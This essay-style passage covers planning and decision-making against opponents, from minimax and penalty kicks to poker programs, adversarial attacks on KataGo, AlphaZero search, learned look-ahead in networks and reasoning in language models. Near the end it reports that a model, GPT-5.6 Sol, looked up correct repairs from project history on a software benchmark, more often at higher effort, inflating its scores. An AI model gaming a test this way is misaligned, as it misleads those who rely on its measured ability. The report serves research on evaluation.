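Any fixed way of making decisions, such as a lending formula, can fail when someone else profits from its mistakes. An enemy officer or a poker player, unlike a fire that a commander is fighting, may study an expert's habits and then steer events towards situations where those habits work badly. Cases that would rarely arise by chance then become common.

### Exploiting a habit

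Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can play paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. But always playing paper is even easier to exploit, because once the first player notices, they can switch to scissors and win every round.

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, whatever the opponent does. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers all two-player games with a finite number of options where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, each side has a strategy, often a random mixture of moves, that guarantees a certain average result against any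 opponent, and no other strategy guarantees a better one.

Finding the right mixture of moves may take long analysis or practice, but using it takes no look-ahead. The player only has to remember how often to make each move, then choose at random at those frequencies. This is another example of amortisation, and here the stored policy still works even against an opponent who knows it.

However, playing rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas a player who had noticed the habit would win every round. The moves also have to be independent. Someone who uses each move a third of the time but never plays the same one twice in a row is easy to beat. After they play rock, they must play paper or scissors, so an opponent who plays scissors will either win or tie.

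### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football resembles rock-paper-scissors, because the goalkeeper usually has to commit to a side before seeing where the ball is going. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, used professional penalties to test the theorem. Course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, reduce his 1,417 kicks to two directions and give the share of kicks that scored:

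| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

If the goalkeeper goes left with probability *g*, a shot to the left scores with probability 0.58*g* + 0.95(1 − *g*), and a shot to the right with probability 0.93*g* + 0.70(1 − *g*). These are equal when *g* is about 0.42, so the kicker then scores about 80% of the time on either side and gains nothing by favouring one. By the same reasoning, the kicker should aim left 38% of the time. In the actual kicks, goalkeepers went left 42% of the time and kickers 40%.

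A kicker who shot left half the time would do worse, but only after goalkeepers noticed. They could then always go left, which would lower the kicker's scoring rate from about 80% to 75.5%. Professionals take too few penalties to learn this from their own results, though goalkeepers can study a kicker's past choices.

Matching the averages isn't enough, since players could still alternate predictably. Palacios-Huerta found that players scored about equally often whichever side they chose, and that each choice didn't depend on earlier ones. He later reported the same for Diego Maradona's career, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021). But one player takes too few penalties to reveal a small bias.

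Other professionals fall further short of the ideal. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs and football teams passed too seldom. Both also switched between options too often, which made them slightly predictable. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year. Their study conflicts less with Palacios-Huerta's than the titles suggest, because with three million pitches they could detect much smaller errors than he could with 1,417 kicks.

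### Comparing military plans

An officer in battle has far too many options to learn a mixture of them. Most Western armies instead teach a formal procedure in which staff officers prepare several plans, score them against a list of criteria and recommend one. The Swedish Army's version in the 1990s had 21 steps. Officers had to describe at least two things the enemy might do and three plans of their own, each carried through to the end of the battle.

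Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, thought an active enemy made this procedure unsuitable. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("A step towards a prescriptive model of military tactical decision making", 2000), he argued that the side that decides faster can force the other to react, and that actions the enemy foresees are less likely to work. He also doubted that three fixed plans could represent a battle, in which each side's actions depend on what the other has just done.

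Thunholm proposed a method called Planning Under Time Pressure, based on earlier work by Klein and John Schmitt. The commander chooses one promising plan early, and the staff then works out the details, simulates the enemy's response and fixes any problems. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarizes two experiments that compared this method with the army's procedure. Officers decided faster with the new method in both experiments, and their decisions were equally good on average in the first and better in the second.

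*Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Rolls, 2020), a Canadian officer's thesis, describes one experiment in more detail. Students on a Swedish staff course planned a division's defence, half with each method, and a panel of experts rated their decisions. The students who compared several plans took 17% longer. About 15% of them rejected a plan that the panel rated above the one they chose, and 15% admitted they had made up their minds while still supposed to be analysing the situation, so their comparison mostly justified a choice they had already made.

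The evidence is thin. Thunholm was testing his own method, and each experiment drew on a single class of students. Experiments that small could easily miss a moderate difference in quality, so finding no difference in the first one doesn't show that the methods were equally good. Klein and his colleagues had even weaker evidence for a similar method, which they tried at Fort Leavenworth in 2003. They observed one improvised brigade staff for two weeks. The participants thought they had planned at least 30% faster than usual, but there was no comparison group to check this against.

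The experiments also don't compare intuition with planning. Both of Thunholm's groups planned, and planners using his own method still look ahead but don't compare alternatives. More seriously, no enemy fought against the plans, so the panel could judge whether a plan looked sound, but not whether it would have surprised anyone or whether the time saved would have mattered.

Lars Henåker, another Swedish officer, came closer to such a test by having officers fight each other in war games. In *Mastering Tactics* (2023), he reports that those who followed the steps of an ideal model of good tactics were more likely to win. Those who looked for consensus before deciding lost more often, according to Swedish Defence University's *PhD thesis explores what influences the outcome of combat* (2023). These are correlations, so better officers may simply have been more likely to follow the model.

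### Simulating the enemy's reply

Military staffs also use war games to test a plan before they carry it out. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional method, in which they move pieces representing units around a large map. The staff makes the first move in the plan, an officer playing the enemy replies, and the staff responds. In chess terms, each exchange is a search three plies deep along a single line.

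War-gaming improves on a commander's mental simulation because someone is trying to make the plan fail. But the officer playing the enemy has usually had the same training as the planners, and may overlook the same possibilities. A real enemy may also have weapons or aims that none of the players has thought of.

Planners can sometimes avoid having to predict the enemy's choice. When Frederick Morgan was planning the 1944 invasion of France, he couldn't calculate how quickly German reserves would arrive, since that depended on Allied deception, bombing and the French resistance. According to Rolls, he instead asked how much opposition the landing could survive. Morgan concluded that it could work if the Germans had no more than twelve full-strength mobile divisions in reserve in France. For the landing to work, no more than three of these could be within reach of Caen on the first day, five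 after two days and nine after eight. His staff still had to look ahead, but they no longer had to guess what the Germans would decide.

### Why hidden cards defeat simple look-ahead

A chess program can estimate the value of a position from the board alone, but in poker the value of a bet also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets another 100 on the last round. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200, so calling breaks even when a third of such bets are bluffs. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time, and strong hands earn nothing extra. The player therefore can't work out how to play strong hands without also deciding how to play weak ones.

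Rock-paper-scissors shows how this defeats ordinary search. Suppose one player writes down a move, and the other then chooses without seeing it. A program playing first looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. All three of its own moves then have a value of zero, so the program may play rock every time. A real opponent would soon respond with paper. The values were correct only as long as the program mixed its own moves.

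*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes a remedy in which the program lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game from the point where the search stops. In rock-paper-scissors, if one of these is "always play paper", then always playing rock has a value of −1. If "always play rock" and "always play scissors" are also options, only playing all three with equal probability guarantees zero, so the search finds that strategy.

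### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve in advance. Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as the same. This gave it a rough strategy for the full game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017).

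During a hand, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached. If the new strategy ignores how the players got there, an opponent may profit by steering play into that part with certain hands. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) explains that if the new strategy gives the opponent no reason to do this, whatever cards they hold, the program is no easier to exploit than with the blueprint alone.

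In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, a very large margin at that level. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) The professionals met in the evenings to discuss weaknesses they had found, particularly in how Libratus answered unusual bet sizes. Libratus adapted too, computing better responses overnight to the sizes they had used most.

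Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, played against five professionals at a time. The minimax theorem doesn't cover games with more than two players, so Pluribus had no guarantee against losing. It combined a blueprint with a limited search in which every player could choose among four ways of continuing. Over 10,000 hands it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, so its advantage is less certain than Libratus's.

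The best measurement of what search added comes from Brown and colleagues' 2018 program, which ran on an ordinary four-core processor. They played three versions of it against two earlier champion programs:

| Average winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 | −11 |
| Blueprint plus ordinary limited search | −10 | −1 |
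| Blueprint plus search with a choice of continuations | +6 | +11 |

Search turned a losing program into a winning one against both opponents. Its blueprint was small and took little computation, so search had a lot to correct, and a better blueprint would probably have gained less. Brown later said in a talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its blueprint 100,000 times larger. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody built the larger blueprint.

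Later programs relied more on neural networks. In 2022 DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, using a learned policy and no search during play. This was strong evidence that a policy can handle hidden information and skilled opponents even in an enormous game. But in 2025 Ataraxos, a program that did search during play, clearly beat one of the best human Stratego players.

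### Beating superhuman Go programs

A program that almost never loses in ordinary play can still have a weakness that ordinary opponents never find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such a weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than any human. They trained a second program, the attacker, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

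The attacker beat KataGo in 97% of games, yet it lost to amateur players. Elo ratings can't represent this result because they assume that strength lies on a single scale. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group first. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected its mistake only one move before losing the ring.

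In that test, KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough to beat the best humans. When KataGo used a million steps, the attacker still won 82% of games, and at ten million it won 72%. Each of those percentages comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helped, but even with 2,400 times as much, KataGo still lost most games to a very weak player. At ten million steps, a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

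Search didn't fix the error because it relied on the same faulty judgment. KataGo's network suggests which moves to examine and estimates who is winning where each line stops. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the search spends little effort on saving it, and lines that will soon lose it look good. The search corrects the error only when it follows a line far enough to reach the capture. With more search steps, it finds the capture earlier in the game, sometimes early enough to escape. The masters who missed the shorter checkmate had a similar problem, because recognition had directed their search to the wrong squares.

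The attacker gained nothing from searching beyond about 600 steps per move. It relied on what it had learned in training about KataGo's mistakes. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the same mistakes by studying the attacker's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

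KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with rings to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also built two defended programs, one trained through nine rounds against new attackers and the other using a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer.

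| Program under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 search steps | Attacker's wins at 65,536 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defensive training | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Search worked much better against some other attacks. One attacker beat the program that had nine rounds of training in 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. How much search helps therefore depends on whether it can reach the point where the mistake becomes obvious.

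Tseng and colleagues also cite a program that mixes the two kinds of network and was harder to beat, but still vulnerable. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but each defence failed against an attacker trained afterwards, usually with a fraction of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The new rings looked only slightly different to a human. A beginner who has learned to capture the inner group first can deal with all of them, but the programs had to learn each variation separately.

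## Game-playing programs with and without search

Programs such as KataGo, the Go program that lost to the ring attack, allow a cleaner test of look-ahead than human experts do, because a time limit shortens a grandmaster's look-ahead but doesn't remove it. In these programs, a neural network supplies the trained intuition, and separate code uses that network to search. Researchers can turn the search off, let the network choose moves alone, and measure how much weaker the program becomes.

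Even this comparison doesn't fully separate intuition from planning, because the network usually learned its moves from search and may also look ahead internally.

### The AlphaZero training loop

Many of the strongest programs use a method that DeepMind introduced in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how the method works.

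The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a suggestion about what to play, and a value, which estimates who will win. Both outputs are random at the start of training.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position. At each step, it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates as more probable, and that shrinks as the search tries them more often. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates most probable and shifts to others if those lead to positions with low values. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

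Suppose the network gives a natural-looking capture a probability of 60%, a quiet defensive move 30%, and all other moves 10%. The search finds that the capture loses a group of stones several moves later, so of its 1,600 simulations it runs 320 on the capture, 1,200 on the defensive move and 80 on the rest. These counts give new probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%, which the program uses to choose its move.

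After the game, the program trains the network on the positions that occurred. For each position it reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small term that discourages extreme settings. Here *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the value the network predicted, π is the search's probability for each move and *p* is the network's. The first part pulls the predicted value towards the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, so in similar positions it will favour the defence before any search begins. The next search starts from better suggestions and can find mistakes that the previous one missed.

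DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But it learned about ladders, forced chases that can cross the whole board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn to read them early. This may be because a long chain of simple steps is easier to work through than to store as a pattern.

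### How people store their own analysis

This loop is amortisation repeated millions of times. The openings chess players memorize also store past analysis, but they help only in the exact positions a player has prepared. Training a network also changes its choices in positions that never came up in training. In this respect, it is more like the way study improves a player's general feel for positions.

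Thinking during games may train people too. In *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025) followed 1,873 Lichess players through hundreds or thousands of games each, over months or years. Players who spent more time planning before their moves improved more, as did those who faced a wider variety of openings.

We would expect this if people learn from their own look-ahead, as AlphaZero does, but the study didn't assign anyone to think longer. Keen players may think longer and also read more chess books. A higher rating could also come from better calculation, with no change in intuition. It would be more convincing to show that slow thinking in one month improves a player's fastest moves in the next.

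### The same network with search on and off

Silver and colleagues trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and entered it in a tournament against earlier programs, with five seconds per move. With search, it reached 5,185 Elo. Its network without search, always choosing the most probable move, reached 3,055, just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. The network's intuition alone was therefore very strong, but search added 2,130 points to its rating. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, but nobody has played enough games to check this.

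Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes it for a smaller chess program built with limited computing power, and *CHSM8* (2026) makes it for another smaller chess program, ChessLFM.

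| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Amount of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Limited-compute chess program | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 0.76 seconds |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows share a rating scale, so ratings in the other rows can't be compared with each other. In every row, search made the same network much stronger, but the returns diminish. In the limited-compute program, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 of the 1,593 points.

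A better network can also make up for a lack of search. ChessLFM took about 30 times as long per move when it searched, but two of the three networks that *CHSM8* introduces, playing without search, outperformed this searching version by about 50 to 70 Elo in direct play.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, saved versions at many stages of training, and had them play with different amounts of search. On a nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times as much computing power needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. At that rate, if one program examines 225 positions per move, a program with 100 times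 the training can match it by examining one.

Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, because search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that might arise.

Whether it is worth training more to search less therefore depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes as much compute as searching for a million moves. Training ten times as much takes another nine million moves' worth of compute and saves 14/15 of the search on each later move, so it reduces total compute only after about 9.6 million moves. A chess player faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It makes sense to memorize the lines of an opening that comes up every week, but to work out the moves at the board if the opening comes up once a decade.

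Hex on this board is also a favourable case for training, because the best networks, with some search, played about as well as a program that plays perfectly. There is no reason to expect training and search to trade off at the same rate in chess, which is far more complicated.

### How strong chess networks are without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to replace search in chess by training a network on its results. They took positions from ten million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. A single processor would have taken about 24 years to produce the 15.3 billion estimates. The trained network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

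The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely.

The network was good at reaching winning positions but couldn't be relied on to finish the game, so the researchers gave it some help from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. In a clearly won position, many moves get the highest possible score. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice among them.

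The program solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorized positions don't explain its strength. But its skill depended on familiar kinds of positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that it dropped towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in unusual places.

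Newer networks are stronger. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained one on games that Leela had played against itself with search. It beats the network of Ruoss and colleagues while using less than a fiftieth of the computing power per move. Monroe and colleagues set their rating scale so that the older network has the 2299 that Ruoss and colleagues gave it, which allows a rough comparison with programs that search:

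| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 |
| Chessformer, choosing the most probable move | 2374 |
| Chessformer, evaluating the position after each legal move | 2466 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

The best network is still 469 points below the best searching program in the table, which gives it an expected score of about 0.06 against that program. It also looks one ply ahead by evaluating the position after each legal move. Without that step, the gap is 561 points. Engines play even better with more time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that an April 2026 rating list of games at slower speeds had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Those ratings are on a different scale from the ones in the table.

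These networks learned to imitate a search and never practised playing without one, which could explain part of the gap. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gave Chessformer that practice by training it further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 Elo, so the lack of practice accounts for little of the gap, at least with this amount of extra training.

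Their tests also show that the network was less accurate when the checkmate was further away. Before the extra training, it solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move, 92.6% of those with a mate in three and 58.0% of those with a mate in five. Training on puzzles alone raised its overall puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating in games by about 258 Elo.

Some researchers call such networks grandmaster-level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" because the evidence comes from online blitz and games between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at classical time limits. The only other record they know of is a five-game exhibition against a player rated above 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network won all five games.

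Search can remain useful as networks improve, because it uses the networks too. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older kind of network in the full Leela program with Chessformer, Leela gained over 100 Elo and later won several tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

### Adding search to a model of human intuition

Programs that predict human moves can also separate intuition from search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses an unchanged copy of Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves without searching, to list the 16 moves a player of a given rating is most likely to choose. Stockfish then evaluates each move by search, and a small additional network uses the results to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

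Matilda predicted the moves of very strong players better than Maia-3 did. The improvement in a standard measure of prediction error was 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 on Lichess, 11.9% for those between 2900 and 3000, and 21.9% above 3000. Part of this could have come from extra training on strong players' games, so Carlson also trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations:

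| Players | Improvement due to search results |
|---|---|
| Chess, 2800–2900 | 2.3% |
| Chess, 2900–3000 | 5.1% |
| Chess, above 3000 | 9.6% |
| Go, strong amateurs | about 0 |
| Go, professionals, 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Go, professionals, 2025 | 2.2% |

The chess results were similar when Carlson replaced Stockfish with Leela. Search results helped most when Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. We would expect this if a strong player first thinks of the natural move and then calculates that it fails.

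Today's experts might owe their results to remembering moves that engines recommend, but the professional Go players of 2014–15 had no superhuman Go programs to learn from. Undetected cheating with an engine, a possible problem in the online chess games, can't explain the early Go result either.

The study provides little evidence about how weaker chess players think. Below 2800, Carlson added Stockfish's evaluations only for some of the slower games, so the lack of a large improvement there doesn't mean that these players don't calculate. The argument about the strongest players also has a gap, because search results identify good moves, and a player may find a good move without calculating, through better intuition than Maia-3's. Matilda shows that separate parts for intuition and search can together predict expert moves well, but not that the expert's brain separates the two.

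### Looking ahead inside a network

So far, "without search" has meant that no separate program explores future positions. But a network performs many layers of computation before it chooses a move, and it could use some of them to look ahead.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead when its search is switched off. They used puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, since those were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square. If it works out the whole line before choosing the knight move, the activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though the rook won't move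 there until White's next move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the original activations at that square must have held information it needed.

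Substituting the activations at the landing square of the third ply lowered the network's confidence, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most important other square, excluding the landing square of the first ply and the square where the position had been changed, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third ply's landing square back to the first ply's. The connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, and it identified the best move for the third ply with 92% accuracy. The probe shows only that the information is present, so the evidence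 that the network uses it comes from the substitutions.

The experiments don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two plies ended on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

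*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe evidence that the middle layers often select a winning move and the last layers replace it with a safer one. A strong player makes the same kind of error when they see a sacrifice but play a solid move out of habit.

### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

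The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it using only rewards. They gave the network no model of the game and no search program, but let it repeat its internal computation three times before each action. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the network rivals programs such as MuZero, which learns a model of the game and searches with it.

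Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more puzzles if they made it wait for a few steps before its first action. That suggests planning, but a network could also benefit from extra time in other ways. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the network's activations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. They then saw these predictions join into routes, which extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle, the network first marked out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Finally, they changed the activations to represent a different route, and the network followed it.

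Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder puzzles in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed a box's planned direction, the network pushed it in the new direction 49% of the time. Some of the failures involved directions that would have made the puzzle unsolvable. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82%.

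A second probe predicted the network's path through the maze fairly well, but changing the activations it used altered the network's next action only 7% of the time. Someone who saw only the predictions might have concluded that the network was following this path as a plan.

The network also seems to have learned when to spend more time planning. Forcing it to wait six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and helped most on puzzles with long solutions. Without the forced wait, it sometimes walked in a circle before making a push it couldn't undo, though every step carried a small penalty. During these circles, its plan changed 60% faster than at other times.

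The two teams disagree about how much this resembles search. Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates its plans, because it abandons routes that don't work. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several plans at once or scores them, and suspect that it keeps improving a single plan. If so, it works more like Klein's fire commanders, who imagined one course of action and repaired it, than like a chess engine comparing thousands of lines. In either case, it chooses actions based on a prediction of what will happen many steps later.

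The lack of an external search program is therefore no evidence that a network doesn't plan. The ratings of search-free chess networks measure how well they play without outside help, and some of that strength may come from look-ahead they have learned to do internally. To test this, researchers have to identify a possible plan inside the network, change it, and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

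## Planning in language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can look ahead inside their networks, as the chess and Sokoban networks do, or in text they write before answering. Developers can switch off the written reasoning, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. The results are harder to interpret than those from turning off a chess program's search, because reasoning text contains much besides look-ahead.

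### Answering at once and reasoning first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network's layers, which allows only a limited number of sequential steps. A model that answers immediately has to fit its calculation into those steps. If it first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, it can use intermediate results in later passes, much as people do in long multiplication on paper.

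Developers train models to reason in this way through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems and code. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and each scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the text of the two right solutions more probable because they score 0.75 above the average, and makes the text of the other six less probable because they score 0.25 below it. Over many problems, the model learns to write whatever tends to precede right answers, such as checking a result or starting again. The model learns from its own successful attempts, whereas AlphaZero learns from a separate search program. Because the program checks only the final answer, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also scores 1.

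Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce this setting. Qwen3's reasoning is cut off at a limit, while Inkling's developers applied a penalty for each token during training. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.05. Writing another 1,000 tokens then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. This training rewards a model for acting in line with the value of computation, without the model having to calculate that value.

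### Where written reasoning helps

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort settings on four tests: 30 problems from a mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer, and 44 software repairs. These are the results for two of the models:

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
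| Competition maths | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 96.7% |
| Science questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 88.8% |
| Command-line tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 70.8% |
| Software repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 56.8% | 47.7% |

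Reasoning helped most in mathematics, where another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, went from 7.3% with reasoning off to 89.7% at low effort. Gains were smaller on science questions and uneven on the two kinds of computer task. Each model tried each computer task only once per setting, so small differences there may be due to chance. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more of the 89 command-line tasks with reasoning off than at high effort.

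With reasoning turned off, a model can still work through a problem in its visible answer, which may be how Claude Sonnet 5 solved most of the maths problems. On computer tasks, it can also try an action and check the result. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it took an average of 21.5 turns with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. With reasoning off, it apparently used trial and error instead of thinking, which cost 4.6 times as much.

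Higher effort can also raise scores because the model looks up the answer more often. The files in the original version of the software test included each project's history, which contained the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history, the model's score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The table uses the corrected version.

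Reasoning does not always improve a language model's answers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark on which reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, logic and strategic games, but did little for factual questions and sometimes made the answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests, and slow thinking hurt performance on the most complex one.

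Much of this resembles the human pattern. Chess players gained most from extra time in tactical positions, where they had to calculate, and reflection helped doctors only if they knew enough about the diseases. The theory-of-mind result is similar to the finding that medical students did worse on complex cases when they reflected.

However, models seem to be worse than people at deciding when to think. Players on Lichess slowed down where deeper search would improve their move, if only slightly. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the effort setting acted more like a fixed multiplier. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, its most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as its cheapest. Models also couldn't reliably pick the right setting from a description of the task.

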